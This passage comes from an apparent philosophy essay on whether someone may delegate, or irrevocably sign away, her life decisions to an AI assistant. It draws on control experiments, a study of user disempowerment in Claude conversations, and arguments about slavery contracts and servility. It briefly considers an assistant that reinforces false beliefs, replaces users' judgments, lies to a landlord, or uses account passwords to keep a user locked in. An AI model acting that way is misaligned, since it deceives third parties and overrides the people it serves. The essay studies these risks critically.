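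A desire theorist has a stronger case that control benefited the participants, because they evidently wanted it enough to pay for it. But this may not convince those who count only well-informed desires, because the participants might have thought the dollar wasted if they had reflected on it. Owens and colleagues regard money that people lose through overconfidence as a straightforward loss of welfare, but are unsure what to say about money people give up because they prefer control.

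The amount people will pay for control is even harder to apply outside the laboratory. We can't calculate the value to Mara of choosing her own job by taking 8 to 15 percent of her salary. The percentage could be much higher, because people may care about a career in a way that they don't care about a logic puzzle. It could also be lower, because giving up a dollar for control is easier than giving up a working knee. The experiments support a more modest conclusion, that many people want some control for its own sake and that most will give it up when keeping it means losing enough. A welfare-based view therefore may not protect Mara from a very good assistant, since its advantage over her could easily be larger than the twenty-point gaps at which the students gave up control.

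These results are compatible with the dignity-based view. Kant said that what has dignity has no equivalent, and people in the laboratory traded away control for about a dollar. But they did so freely and gave up only one minor exercise of their agency, which a Kantian has no objection to. Even if people were willing to sell the right to decide altogether, this would only establish what they would accept, while the dignity-based view concerns what others may do to them. Someone who would happily sell her bicycle for $50 still has a complaint against a thief who takes it and leaves $60.

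A very high price wouldn't prove that people have dignity, either. Some people would refuse any offer for a dead parent's letters, but that doesn't give the letters dignity. The results would be more troubling for someone who defended dignity by claiming that everybody finds control priceless, which neither Kant nor Korsgaard does. The experiments are still somewhat useful to Kantians, who think people ought to help one another pursue their ends. If Mara would pay nothing to choose her own broadband contract, an assistant that offers to choose it for her is probably helping her.

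### Nursing homes and neonatal wards

Control may also improve people's lives in ways they don't anticipate when they decide how much to pay for it. The best-known evidence comes from *The Effects of Choice and Enhanced Personal Responsibility for the Aged* (1976), in which the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin compared residents on two floors of a Connecticut nursing home. On one floor, the administrator told residents how much they could decide for themselves, and they could choose a plant to look after and which night to see a film. On the other floor, he emphasized the staff's responsibility for residents, nurses watered the plants, and the staff assigned the film nights. Three weeks later, the residents with more responsibility were happier and more active. In a 1977 follow-up, Rodin and Langer reported that this group was still doing better after eighteen months and that fewer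 of its members had died.

The study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It was small, and Langer and Rodin assigned whole floors to each treatment, so differences between the floors could have affected the results. The residents given more responsibility received several things at once, including an encouraging talk and a plant to care for, and any of these might have helped them. Langer and Rodin later published a correction that weakened the statistical evidence for the difference in deaths.

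The psychologist Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home. Residents who could decide when the visits took place did better than those whose visitors came at random, but so did residents who were just told in advance when a visitor was coming. This suggests that some of the apparent benefit of control comes from predictability, which an assistant could provide without letting Mara decide anything. After the visits ended, Schulz and Barbara Hanusa found that the groups that had benefited had declined. Giving people control and then withdrawing it may leave them worse off than before.

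The people in these studies had lost control over almost everything, so even choosing a film night may have made a noticeable difference to them. Mara has a job and runs her own household. She would probably lose little health or happiness by letting an AI decide about her lease, though if she handed over every decision for years, she might come to resemble the residents who had no choices. The studies also can't show how much people would benefit from control if they used it badly, because a poor choice of film does little harm.

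Deciding can also make people feel worse. In *Tragic Choices* (2009), Simona Botti, Kristina Orfali and Sheena Iyengar studied American and French parents whose infants had died after doctors withdrew life support. The American parents had made the decision themselves, while in France the doctors had made it. In interviews, the American parents expressed more guilt and doubt about what had happened. The two countries differ in many other ways, so the researchers also asked some people to imagine being a parent who made this decision, and others to imagine a doctor making it for them. Those who imagined deciding for themselves felt worse, yet they were reluctant to give up the choice.

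Imagined grief is weaker evidence than real grief, but the experiments agree with the interviews. Both make it harder to use the laboratory prices in a theory of well-being. People may insist on keeping a decision that will make them miserable, so the amount they are willing to pay for control may not reflect how much better they will feel for having it. A hedonist would say that the French parents were better off for not deciding. A desire theorist would have to weigh the wish to decide against the wish to be free of guilt, and might recommend that doctors offer to make the decision without insisting on it. The parents' case differs from Mara's in an important way, because the decision was about their child's life and not their own.

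### Handing decisions to Claude

The evidence on how people hand decisions to AI is newer and mostly observational. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, examined conversations that took place between 12 and 19 December 2025. On their definition, a person is disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. A conversation rarely reveals what someone's values are, so they measured the potential for disempowerment instead and distinguished three kinds:

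- Reality distortion potential exists when the AI could leave a user with false beliefs, for example by agreeing that her neighbors are spying on her.
- Value judgment distortion potential exists when she leaves moral judgments to the AI, such as whether her partner is a bad person.
- Action distortion potential exists when she hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, such as what to write to an estranged brother.

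Another Claude model rated the conversations on a scale from none to severe. On a test set, its ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time. Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three severe kinds, at 0.076 percent of conversations, and the other two each occurred more than once in ten thousand. If an assistant had a hundred million conversations a day, about 76,000 would involve severe reality distortion potential. With moderate cases included, Sharma and colleagues found a rate of about 8 percent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent in those about health, and less than 1 percent in those about software development. Mara's decisions about her knee and about living near her brother both fall in areas with higher rates.

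Some users treated the AI as a master. They called it "master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and deferred to it about relationships and money. This was rare, and users who looked up to the AI more often treated it as an expert or mentor. The category also includes some role play, and conversations the classifier included by mistake because the user wanted the AI to be the servant. Sharma and colleagues count this submission as a factor that makes disempowerment more likely, not as disempowerment itself.

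They take the same view of deference in general. Children appropriately defer to their parents, and adults sometimes choose to put themselves under another person's authority. Deference is disempowering if it gives someone false beliefs or inauthentic judgments, or leads her to act in ways that don't fit her values. Losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering either, as when people who have satellite navigation forget how to steer by the stars. On this account, the woman who knowingly leaves her decisions to an assistant so that she can go swimming may not be disempowered.

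The definition has a stranger result when the assistant takes over unasked. It covers actions that others take on a person's behalf, so if the assistant signs a lease that fits Mara's values, her situation seems to meet the test, unless choosing for herself is one of those values. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI risks disempowering a user when it replaces her value judgments with its own, even if its intentions are good. But an assistant that got Mara's values exactly right would not be replacing them with its own, and she could still complain that it had no right to sign.

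In a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This held for all three kinds of disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people's short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, but acknowledge that the ratings could also reflect "a robust human desire to defer". The ratings are weak evidence about well-being in either direction, because they apply to whole conversations, come only from people who chose to give them, and don't show whether the same users would have liked a more restrained reply even better.

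However, conversations in which users had apparently acted against their own values scored well below average, probably because many contained expressions of regret. Signs of such actions appeared in 0.018 percent of conversations in the December sample. Typically, users sent a partner or relative a message that the AI had written and then felt that it hadn't come from them. One group of summaries includes the phrases "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". By contrast, users who had adopted false beliefs gave above-average ratings, which suggests that most hadn't noticed anything wrong.

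The true number of regretted actions is probably higher, because people who regret following an AI's advice may never go back and tell it. The 0.018 percent is also a share of all conversations, most of which involve no handed-over decision, so it doesn't measure the rate of regret among people who hand over decisions. The researchers had no comparison group either. People regret many messages they wrote themselves, and unless we know how many, we can't tell whether the AI made things worse.

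Randomized trials avoid that problem because they compare people who use an AI with similar people who don't or who use it differently. Sharma and colleagues mention two 2025 trials of sustained AI use, one led by Hannah Rose Kirk and the other by Lennart Luettgau. Neither found clear long-term benefits for well-being, although participants in Luettgau's trial readily followed the AI's personal advice. The assistants in those trials were evidently not as good for people as Mara's is supposed to be. A welfare theorist can cite this as a reason for her to keep deciding for now, but that reason would disappear if assistants became good enough.

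## Whether a person can sign away the right to decide

If assistants did become good enough, Mara might want to stop making decisions permanently. The binding arrangement would let her do that, and she could not reverse it. The most similar agreement that philosophers have studied closely is a more extreme one, a contract in which a person sells herself into slavery.

### Waiving a right and relinquishing it

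Feinberg (1977), in *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life*, pointed out that people who call a right inalienable may mean that nobody can give up the thing it protects, or only that nobody can give up the right itself. A man who gives away his property and lives by begging still has the right to acquire more. If the law let him renounce that right for good, he could live in a house or wear a coat but never own either.

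A person can likewise waive the right to liberty or relinquish it. Feinberg imagines a man who locks himself in a room and throws away the key, having arranged for people to bring food and collect his garbage at nine each morning. If he changes his mind at ten, he has to wait twenty-three hours to get out. He has no liberty that day, but he has only waived his right to it. Someone who contracts to be a slave for life, in return for a million dollars paid in advance to a favorite cause, has relinquished the right.

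In the most familiar kind of waiver, a person who gives up a right can change her mind at any moment. Feinberg adds a stricter kind that lasts for a fixed period. In his imagined example, volunteers at a spring festival hunt one another in a forest for an hour, and no player can reclaim his right to life until the hour is up. Feinberg thinks this differs only in degree from renouncing the right permanently.

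By these standards, Mara waives her right to decide when she delegates and relinquishes it when she enters the binding arrangement. If she gave the assistant control for a year with no way out, she would be in the same position as the players in the forest.

Delegating is also more than waiving a right. A landowner who lets a stranger cross her field waives a right without making him her agent, whereas Mara authorizes the assistant to act in her name for as long as she allows it. Medieval lawyers disagreed about whether the Roman people had given their emperor this kind of revocable authority, though both sides assumed that the people had consented. According to Ellerman, in *Inalienable Rights*, some held that the people had transferred their power to him irrevocably, which supported absolute monarchy. Others held that they had only granted him its use, which supported popular sovereignty.

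Taking authority back doesn't undo what the assistant has already done with it. If the assistant agrees to surgery on Mara's knee and the surgeon operates on Monday, she can't reverse the operation by ending the delegation on Friday. Even revocable delegation is therefore riskier for surgery than for a lease.

A stricter view would forbid her to delegate at all. It would make her right what Feinberg calls mandatory, meaning that she would have to exercise it, as children have to exercise their right to schooling. Feinberg finds such rights demeaning for adults. Her right could instead be discretionary but inalienable, so that she may leave it unused indefinitely but cannot give it up. She could then delegate, but she could not enter the binding arrangement. This combination is attractive, but it needs an argument, since people can give away most other things that belong to them.

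### The terms of a slavery contract

*Voluntary Slavery* (Frederick 2014) sets out the terms of a typical slavery contract. One person takes on a duty to obey all of another's commands. She cannot release herself from this duty, though the owner can, and the owner may use force to make her obey. An employee also agrees to follow orders, but only about the job and during working hours. If she walks out, she may owe compensation, but nobody may force her to return.

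Ellerman, in *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, notes that Roman law let a free person over twenty be sold into slavery and share in the price. John Locke rejected any agreement that gave a master the power to kill, but he accepted that people could sell themselves into what he called "drudgery". In the decade before the American Civil War, at least six states passed laws allowing free Black people to become slaves voluntarily. Few of those who used these laws can have had a real choice. But Ellerman thinks that if lack of consent were all that was wrong with slavery, genuine consent would make it acceptable.

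The binding arrangement resembles the slavery contract because Mara cannot release herself, but it is much narrower, covering only four kinds of decision. In some ways it is closer to the old English law of marriage, which suspended a wife's separate legal existence and let her own property only in her husband's name. Ellerman imagines a modern version for either sex, in which a competent adult agrees to become the "dependent" of a guardian, who makes contracts and holds property for both. If the guardian were an assistant, this would be roughly the binding arrangement extended to all of Mara's affairs.

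### Arguments that the contract is impossible

Kant argues in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), at about 6:330, that nobody can become a slave by contract. With the steps filled in, the argument is this:

1. Only a person can make a contract, because only a person can take on an obligation.
2. Someone who gave up all her freedom to another would cease to be a person in law and become his property.
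3. Property has no obligations, so she would have no duty to obey him.
4. The contract would therefore abolish the party it was supposed to bind, and so it is void, however willing she was.

Kant also considers a man who sells only his services but sets no limit on them. He thinks this man in effect sells himself, because a master who may use a man's powers as he pleases may also exhaust them, as planters did on the sugar islands. He concludes that people may hire themselves out only for work of a definite kind and amount.

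Frederick rejects the second and third steps. A slave resembles property because someone owns her, but she is still a person. Societies with slavery recognized this when they punished slaves for crimes, since only a person can be guilty of one. In a post for OUPblog, he also answers the related argument that an owner with no duties to his slave cannot have a contract with her. A customer who pays a courier in advance has no further duties under the contract, but the courier still has to deliver the parcel.

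The courier example is of limited help because the courier keeps all her other rights while she carries the parcel and can complain if the customer robs her, whereas a slave would have no standing to complain about anything her owner did to her. Still, Frederick is right that a slave could have duties, and without the third step Kant's contradiction disappears. The remaining objection, that no agreement between persons should leave one of them without any claims on the other, is a good moral one, but it doesn't make the contract impossible.

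Kant's exception for criminals supports the same conclusion, because it implies that human beings can lose this standing through their own wrongdoing. Kant could answer that forfeiting a right through one's own fault differs from giving it away, a distinction Feinberg finds in Locke and in the jurist William Blackstone. But Kant would then have to explain why people cannot give away a right that they can forfeit.

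Under the binding arrangement, Mara could still vote, marry, speak her mind and sue her neighbors, so she would keep some of her freedom and remain a person in law. But Kant's rule about definite work would be harder for her to satisfy, because she would be agreeing to take whatever jobs the assistant chose for the rest of her life.

Ellerman's own argument starts from the fact that nobody can hand over responsible agency. The law may give a slave the role of a tool, but she cannot become one. She can only obey, and obeying is itself something a responsible person does. Courts accept this in criminal cases, where a servant who knowingly helps his master commit a crime is also guilty and cannot excuse himself by saying he was only an instrument. Ellerman concludes that a legal system enforces a fiction when it treats obedience as fulfilling a contract to hand over agency. He traces this argument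 to the Protestant Reformation, when Martin Luther wrote that no one can believe on another's behalf.

Frederick replies that the contract transfers a right but not a power. In his *OUPblog* example, a man called Guy agrees to act as a woman called Doll directs. Guy gives her the right to direct his actions, but he still controls his own movements and sometimes uses that control to disobey her. People often keep the power to do something after giving up the right to do it, as when someone who has sold her car can still drive it away.

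This seems to me a decisive reply only to the claim that the transfer cannot happen.

Ellerman could accept this and still object to the mismatch between Mara's legal status and the facts about her. Guardianship suits infants and people with advanced dementia because they cannot manage their affairs, but a competent adult doesn't become incompetent by signing a document. This version of the argument rests on the moral premise that the law should treat competent people as competent. It also has the advantage of being narrower. Ellerman believes the original argument invalidates ordinary employment too, because nobody can transfer her actions for an hour any more than for a lifetime. If so, Mara's present job at the furniture firm rests on an invalid contract.

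### Mill on being free not to be free

Mill discusses the slavery contract in chapter 5 of *On Liberty*. His argument has four steps:

1. Society should leave a person's voluntary acts alone out of consideration for his liberty. His choosing something is evidence that he finds it desirable, or at least bearable.
2. Someone who sells himself as a slave gives up all use of his liberty after that one act.
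3. He thereby defeats the purpose that justified letting him choose, and his remaining a slave is no longer evidence that slavery suits him.
4. The principle of freedom therefore cannot require that he be "free not to be free".

The point about evidence is stronger. Each month that Mara keeps a delegation she could revoke suggests that it suits her. Under the binding arrangement, her staying would show nothing, and her protests, the best evidence that something was wrong, would have no effect. This evidence would matter less if everyone knew the assistant was as reliable as the example assumes, but nobody signing such an agreement could know that.

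The slogan about freedom is weaker. People reduce their future freedom when they enlist in the army, have children or spend their savings. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin drew from Mill the principle that paternalism is justified only to preserve a wider range of freedom for the person concerned. But that principle would also let the assistant block Mara's investment in her friend's restaurant to protect her later options.

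Sneddon (2001), in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, thinks that Dworkin and Mill focus on the wrong value. He distinguishes shallow autonomy, making choices that one wants to be moved by, from deep autonomy, ruling one's own life according to what one thinks worth wanting. A patient who lets a physician decide her treatment gives up some shallow autonomy but may keep her deep autonomy, because good health helps her live as she has decided to. Delegating decisions to an AI assistant could be reasonable for the same reason. Someone who sells herself into slavery uses a shallow choice to give up her right to deep autonomy, and Sneddon believes that the deeper right should prevail.

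His main reason is that slavery treats equals unequally. All normal adults have a right to rule themselves because they have the capacity to do so, which depends on how their brains are built. Signing a contract doesn't change a person's brain, so it cannot change her moral status.

Sneddon's argument can't apply to rights in general, because Mara loses her right to a bicycle when she sells it, even though the sale doesn't change her brain. Sneddon therefore needs to treat the right to self-rule as part of a person's standing, unlike her rights over particular things. This is plausible and fits Darwall's view of a competent adult's authority over her own choices. If that authority comes from what Mara is, she still has it after she signs.

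### Arguments for letting people sign

Robert Nozick wrote in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. Frederick remarks that Nozick gave no argument for this. Ellerman cites a report that Nozick later accepted that some rights should be inalienable.

Kershnar (2003), in *A liberal argument for slavery*, argues that people can waive their right not to be enslaved, so a slavery contract violates no rights, and that there is a general presumption in favor of letting people make the contracts they want. The contract may have bad consequences, but for a liberal that alone is not enough to forbid it. He suggests that it might be useful when an offender agrees to become a slave to escape a harsh punishment.

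Feinberg's distinction reveals a gap in Kershnar's argument. Mara can waive her right to decide about her knee one day at a time, but it doesn't follow that she can waive it today for all future days. Kershnar's conclusion requires that she be able to relinquish the right, which defenders of inalienable rights deny.

Feinberg gave the most developed case that she does. In *Harm to Self* (1986), he defended a personal sovereignty that others must respect whatever the results. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* explains that this sovereignty includes the freedom to give up some or all of one's future freedom, and even sovereignty itself. On this view, the person who chooses now has authority over her later self. If young people knowingly take up smoking, the state has no right to stop them on the ground that they will regret it at sixty. Feinberg does require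 a choice to be voluntary enough, and he sets a higher standard when the possible harm is greater or harder to reverse. Mara would therefore have to understand a lifelong arrangement much better than a one-year lease.

Feinberg's position shows that one can respect agency regardless of the results without calling it inalienable. Someone who cares above all about Mara's authority might conclude that it includes the right to give that authority up.

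The difficulty comes when, at forty-six, she tells the assistant to stop. She is still competent, and the decision is about her own knee. On Feinberg's view, the choice she signed at thirty-six still binds her. But a surgeon who has a patient's signed consent must not operate if the patient withdraws it beforehand, and most people would think worse of a surgeon who operated anyway on the grounds that the signature was valid. It is hard to see why an older signature on a broader document should count for more.

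The law lets people give up more control over their money. In many countries they can put savings into a trust that they cannot undo, or exchange them for a pension that they cannot cash in. Ellerman quotes Hegel's explanation that a person can withdraw her will from external things but not from her own personality. By this reasoning, Mara could sign away decisions about her investments, but not about her knee or her working life. Her home falls somewhere in between, since a lease is a financial commitment but she has to live in the flat.

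### How an assistant differs from a slave-owner

Some objections to slavery depend on the owner's motives and are much weaker here. An owner profits from the slave's work, but the assistant has no use for Mara's labor and may have no interests of its own. The company that runs the assistant does have interests, and if customers cannot leave, it can profit by raising its fee.

Payment raises a related problem. Frederick notes that someone who sells herself into slavery has to receive and use up the price before the slavery begins, because afterwards her owner could order her to hand it over. But everything Mara wants from the binding arrangement comes after she signs. Unless she kept a right to sue over bad decisions, she could not insist on the benefits for which she gave up her say.

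Engineers can also build an assistant to return control, either automatically after two years or once Mara has repeated her request for thirty days. With either design she would waive her right, in one of Feinberg's senses, without relinquishing it. An assistant that released her only when it judged her ready would be different, because she would depend on its decision to regain control. A slave whose owner could free her was likewise still a slave until he did, even if she had good reason to expect it.

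The arrangement would also be lopsided, since the company could change the software whenever it liked while Mara could change nothing. It might also bind her more tightly than a contract could. Mill approved of the law treating slavery contracts as void, which meant no court would enforce them. That protects people only when the owner needs a court. An assistant that controlled the passwords to Mara's accounts could hold her to the arrangement without one, so the law would have to require the company to build in a way out.

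Ellerman's claim that nobody can hand over responsible agency fits software less well than slavery. A slave-owner gets his work done through the slave's actions, whereas the assistant can move Mara's savings and sign her lease while she is asleep, although only she can go to work or do her exercises. Ellerman's complaint about legal status and Sneddon's argument apply to all four matters, because both concern Mara herself, regardless of who holds power over her. Kant's argument would apply only if the arrangement grew to cover everything.

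Mill's point about evidence still applies too. The assistant may correctly predict which job and flat Mara will prefer in ten years but be wrong about whether she will mind having no say.

### What irrevocability costs

On a welfare-based view, Mara should sign only if the binding arrangement is likely to make her life go better than delegation would. Frederick describes people who might benefit from being unable to change their minds. One is weak-willed and knows he will quit as soon as things get hard, like an addict who asks a clinic to ignore his later pleas. Another finds choosing so distressing that he would accept much poorer decisions to be rid of it. Mara might likewise give up physiotherapy in the third week if she could, or lie awake wondering whether to cancel the delegation.

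Suppose, with invented numbers, that her well-being would come out as follows:

| | If it goes well | If it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | 100 | 60 |
| Binding arrangement | 105 | 28 |

When things go well, the binding arrangement gains her 5 units because she sticks to the plan. When they go badly, it costs her 32, because under delegation she would have taken her decisions back early. Let *p* be the chance that things go badly, and assume that it is the same for both. The binding arrangement is better on average only if

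5(1 − p) > 32p

which means that *p* must be below 5/37, or about 13.5 percent. At 10 percent she gains 1.3 units on average by signing, and at 20 percent she loses 2.4.

The chance of trouble has to stay below 13.5 percent over the whole length of the arrangement. If the risk is the same every year, and the loss is 32 whenever trouble comes, the yearly risk has to stay below about 1.4 percent for a ten-year arrangement and about 0.5 percent for a thirty-year one. Trouble would include mistakes by the assistant, a change in Mara's values, or a change in the company's owners. Frederick rejects lifelong slavery contracts for a similar reason, that people are fallible, though he thinks fixed-term ones should be enforceable.

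The numbers above don't include any value that control has as part of her well-being. If being unable to take her decisions back lowers her well-being by 3 units whatever else happens, the threshold falls to 2/37, or about 5.4 percent. If it lowers her well-being by 5 units or more, signing is never worthwhile.

She may also have a better alternative than plain delegation, such as a thirty-day wait before she can take back control. Suppose the wait would stop her from quitting on a bad morning, and would give her 104 if things went well and 58 if they went badly. Compared with that, the binding arrangement would gain her only 1 unit if things went well and lose her 30 if they went badly, so it would be the better choice only if the chance of trouble were below 1/31, or about 3.2 percent. A welfare theorist will usually prefer a delayed exit to no exit.

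All of these answers depend on the size of the risk, so a sufficiently safe assistant could make the binding arrangement the better choice. Kant's answer does not. If a contract to give up one's standing is void, it is void whether the risk is 1 percent or zero. Arneson considers this kind of refusal a mistake. He argues that rational agency is a set of abilities that people have to varying degrees, and that its value is large but finite. He says a dying patient in severe pain who can do nothing but crossword puzzles may reasonably give up her last months of agency for relief. A Kantian would reply that dignity is not a quantity, so showing that abilities come in degrees doesn't show that dignity can be traded for other goods.

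The two answers also differ about what follows when Mara changes her mind. On Kant's reasoning, if the arrangement was void, she never owed the assistant obedience and breaks no promise by taking her decisions back. A welfare theorist who recommended signing has more difficulty, because releasing her might well do her more good that day than holding her to the agreement. But if the assistant released her whenever she protested, the arrangement would be ordinary delegation, and she would lose the extra 5 units that were the reason for signing.

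## Whether people owe it to themselves to keep deciding

Mara can end the delegation whenever she likes, so it avoids the main problem with the binding arrangement. As long as she hands over only her own affairs, nobody else has much to complain about. If it would still be wrong for her to delegate most of her life, she must be wronging herself.

### Kant on guardians and servility

In *What is Enlightenment* (1784), Kant describes immaturity as the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance. He blames adults for their immaturity when they lack courage, not understanding. His examples (8:35) are people who rely on a book in place of their own understanding, a pastor in place of their own conscience, and a doctor to decide what they eat. In another translation, such a person says, "I have no need to think, if only I can pay".

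Kant doesn't claim that the pastor or the doctor gives bad advice, so he would have the same worry about an excellent assistant. But his example of the doctor is less convincing than that of the pastor. Mara lacks the understanding to read a scan of her own knee, so by Kant's definition she is not to blame for relying on a doctor. A pastor can't replace her conscience, because conscience is her own judgement of what she has done or is about to do.

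Kant also accepts that people may follow directions. Later in the essay (8:37), he says an officer on duty must carry out his orders but should be free to publish criticisms of them as a scholar. Mara could likewise live in the flat the assistant chose and still think it chose badly. On this reading, she becomes immature when she stops forming her own views, which may happen long after she starts delegating.

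Kant's duty against servility, in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (about 6:434–437), concerns a person's standing in relation to others. He tells readers not to let others trample on their rights, not to accept favors they could do without, and not to flatter or beg, and he objects even to kneeling before heavenly things. He warns that someone who makes himself a worm can't complain when people step on him. Mara does nothing servile in this sense if she uses the assistant much as she would use a lawyer, though the few Claude users who treated the AI as their master came closer to servility.

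### The Deferential Wife

Hill begins *Servility and self-respect* (1973) by asking why servility seems to be a moral fault. If servile people sacrifice only their own interests, it is hard to see what right anyone else has to complain. His best-known example is the Deferential Wife. She wears what her husband likes, entertains the guests he wants, and moves to a new city for his career without giving much weight to the friends she leaves behind. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she considers them less important than his. She is happy and denies that anyone is violating her rights.

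Hill thinks the deferential wife is servile because she either misunderstands her moral rights or doesn't value them enough. She may believe that a wife's wishes properly count for less, or she may know that hers count equally but hardly care. A woman who gives way to her husband to protect her children need not be servile, because she knows her rights and has a good reason not to insist on them. Hill condemns servility on Kantian grounds. He argues that morality gives everyone the same basic standing, so anyone who respects morality should respect their own place in it. This applies to the wife even if her husband is kind and she never suffers.

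Mara's reasons for delegating therefore matter more than how much she delegates. If she lets the assistant choose her flat because it is better at comparing leases, or because she would rather go swimming, she still thinks of the decision as hers. The assistant also serves her interests, whereas Hill's Deferential Wife neglects her own. Hill's Self-Deprecator is a closer match for what could go wrong. He has a low opinion of himself and concludes that his failings give him less right to consideration than other people. Mara would make the same mistake if she came to believe she had less right to run her life because the assistant would run it better.

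But an observer could find this hard to detect. Two people might give an assistant the same instructions, one to save time and the other because she thinks she has no right to decide.

### Being ready to answer for it

Andrea Westlund's *Selflessness and Responsibility for Self* (2003) asks whether the Deferential Wife is autonomous. If autonomy only requires people to endorse their motives on reflection, she could easily qualify, because she wholeheartedly approves of her deference. Westlund proposes instead that autonomous people hold themselves answerable to outside criticism. Jackson (2018), in *Phenomenology of Autonomy in Westlund and Wheelis*, recounts Westlund's example of a friend who asks the wife why she is moving to Minneapolis. The wife cannot connect the move to any reason of her own, and can reply only that the job is a great opportunity for her husband and "I just want him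 to have what he wants; that's all".

Deference is compatible with autonomy if the person can give a reason for deferring. Jackson gives the example of someone who always defers to her mother because she thinks her mother is wise and loves her. In *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, Westlund says that talk of "owning" one's motives interests her because it suggests that people are answerable for them. She says she was never much tempted by the idea that self-government means rule by a "true" self.

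Mara meets this condition when she delegates. If someone asks why she lives by the canal, she can say that the assistant found the flat, that its earlier choices turned out well, and that she hates viewing flats. Ten years later she may not know why it chose her current job, but she would still meet the condition if she could defend her policy of letting it choose and took criticism of that policy seriously. The condition therefore permits her to delegate nearly everything. Jackson would add that she has to see the alternatives as really open to her. A person could keep repeating a good defense of delegation for years after it stopped occurring to her that she might do anything else.

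Garnett, in *Ghost-Written Lives*, points out that some deferential people understand what they are doing and can explain it. He thinks their autonomy is reduced anyway, because someone else rules them. He calls a person practically deferential if she treats someone's desire for something, whatever it is, as an especially weighty reason to bring it about. A robbery victim treats the robber's wishes this way because he has a gun, whereas the Deferential Wife does so without being threatened.

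According to Garnett, a person who freely chooses such a life is "autonomously nonautonomous". He compares her to a woman who has always dreamed of being a soldier, enlists, and then has to obey orders. In another example, a young man who wants to be an architect takes over the family farm because his father tells him to and he believes sons should obey. He has chosen to obey, so he keeps some control over his life, but Garnett says the life is partly ghost-written, like a novel whose author takes the plot from someone else.

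Garnett does not count following an expert as practical deference. Suppose a patient discovers that his doctor has a grudge against him and prescribed medicine X to harm him, though she believes medicine Y is best. If he is deferring to her expertise, he will take Y. Mara could test herself in the same way by imagining that the assistant judges the canal flat best for her, but the assistant's manufacturer wants her in a building it owns. If she would take the canal flat, she is following the assistant's judgement. If she would move wherever the manufacturer wanted, simply because it wanted her to, then the manufacturer rules her.

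By this test, ordinary delegation does not put a person under someone else's rule. Garnett allows that relying on someone's judgement can also undermine autonomy, but he offers no theory of when it does. His comparison with novels suggests that it often might, since a novelist who gets her plot from a brilliant editor is no more its author than one who gets it from a domineering father.

### What Mara remains responsible for

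Arthur Kuflik argued in *The Inalienability of Autonomy* (1984) that people can't hand over their responsibility for judging what is right. In *Computers in control* (1999), he applied a similar idea to machines. He thinks a moral agent can reasonably defer to a person or computer with greater expertise, but must keep what he calls "background-oversight" responsibility. She has to check from time to time that the expert is doing what she authorized, and be ready to withdraw that authority if it isn't.

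Mara can exercise this oversight without redoing the assistant's work, which she would do worse. She can check whether it stayed within its budget, whether it favored landlords who pay its manufacturer, and whether her last two moves went well. If she never checks, and the assistant gets her a low rent by lying to the landlord, she can't excuse herself by saying that it was in charge. Kuflik also warns that people who lose touch with the experience that went into a system's design become less able to notice its errors, so relying on the system magnifies the human fallibility it was supposed to reduce.

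Mara owes much of this responsibility to other people, such as the landlord. It gives her a strong reason to supervise decisions that affect others, but a weaker one to supervise her choice of physiotherapist.

Kuflik also thinks people should do some tasks themselves even if a computer is more reliable, such as choosing a present for a friend or solving the daily crossword. Someone who has a machine fill in her crossword misses the point of doing it. A present is supposed to express the giver's thought about her friend, so a better present that she had no part in choosing may be worth less. Choosing a home could be like this for some people, but for many it is closer to booking a dentist's appointment. Kuflik thinks a meaningful life requires people to actively use their own faculties and connect with others, which limits how much of it anyone else can live for them. A welfare theorist could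 accept this, since it is a claim about what makes a life good.

### The paradox of duties to oneself

If Mara owes her brother $500, he can tell her to forget about it. In *On Duties to Oneself* (1959), Marcus Singer used this familiar power of release to argue that nobody can have duties to herself:

1. If Mara owes someone a duty, that person has a right against her.
2. Anyone who has a right against her can give it up, and so release her from the duty.
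3. If Mara owed a duty to herself, she could therefore release herself from it.
4. But nobody can release herself from a duty, since she would not be bound by something she could cancel whenever she liked.
5. So Mara can't owe herself a duty.

Paul Schofield (2015) answers that one person can occupy different standpoints, for example at different times in her life. If Mara spends all her savings at thirty-six, she has a complaint at sixty that she can't waive in advance from her standpoint at thirty-six. On this view, she might owe it to her older self not to let her ability to decide weaken. She would owe her older self much less over a one-year lease. Schofield's reply conflicts with Feinberg's view that the person who chooses now has authority over her later self. Schofield also needs some limit on what later selves can demand, because otherwise Mara would wrong herself with every bad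 investment.

Daniel Muñoz (2020) and Janis Schaab (2021) reject step 4 instead. Schaab argues that the step relies on the mistaken assumption that people who can release themselves from a duty can never violate it. Suppose Mara has committed herself to doing her knee exercises every morning. One morning she stays in bed, still believing that she ought to get up. She could have released herself by reconsidering and dropping the commitment, but she didn't, so she has violated it. Muñoz likewise holds that people can coherently release themselves from a duty.

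This seems right, but it supports only weak duties. If Mara thinks carefully about delegation and decides that she no longer has to choose her own flats, she has released herself from the duty and does nothing wrong by delegating. The duty still applies if she gradually comes to depend on an assistant without deciding to, which is probably how most people would come to rely on one.

A Kantian who wants a duty that Mara can't cancel has to reject one of the earlier steps. Kant himself answered the paradox (about 6:417–418) by distinguishing the human being as a part of nature from the same human being as a free person who can place herself under obligation. Hill's account avoids the problem more simply. His servile characters fail to respect the moral standing that everyone has and that no one can give up. But it is then less clear that they owe the duty to themselves, since it may only be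 a duty about themselves.

### Velleman on trading one's person for benefits

In *A Right of Self-Termination?*, Velleman (1999) tries to explain why some things about people are not theirs to trade. He had just begun a year of chemotherapy when he heard another philosopher, who was smoking at the time, defend the right to choose a shorter life with smoking over a longer one without it. Velleman felt personally insulted, and came to think the smoker had implied that a person's death matters only because it deprives them of benefits, a loss that other benefits could make up for.

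His argument starts from Darwall's analysis of a person's good as what it would be rational to want for her sake:

1. To want something for Mara's sake is to want it out of concern for Mara.
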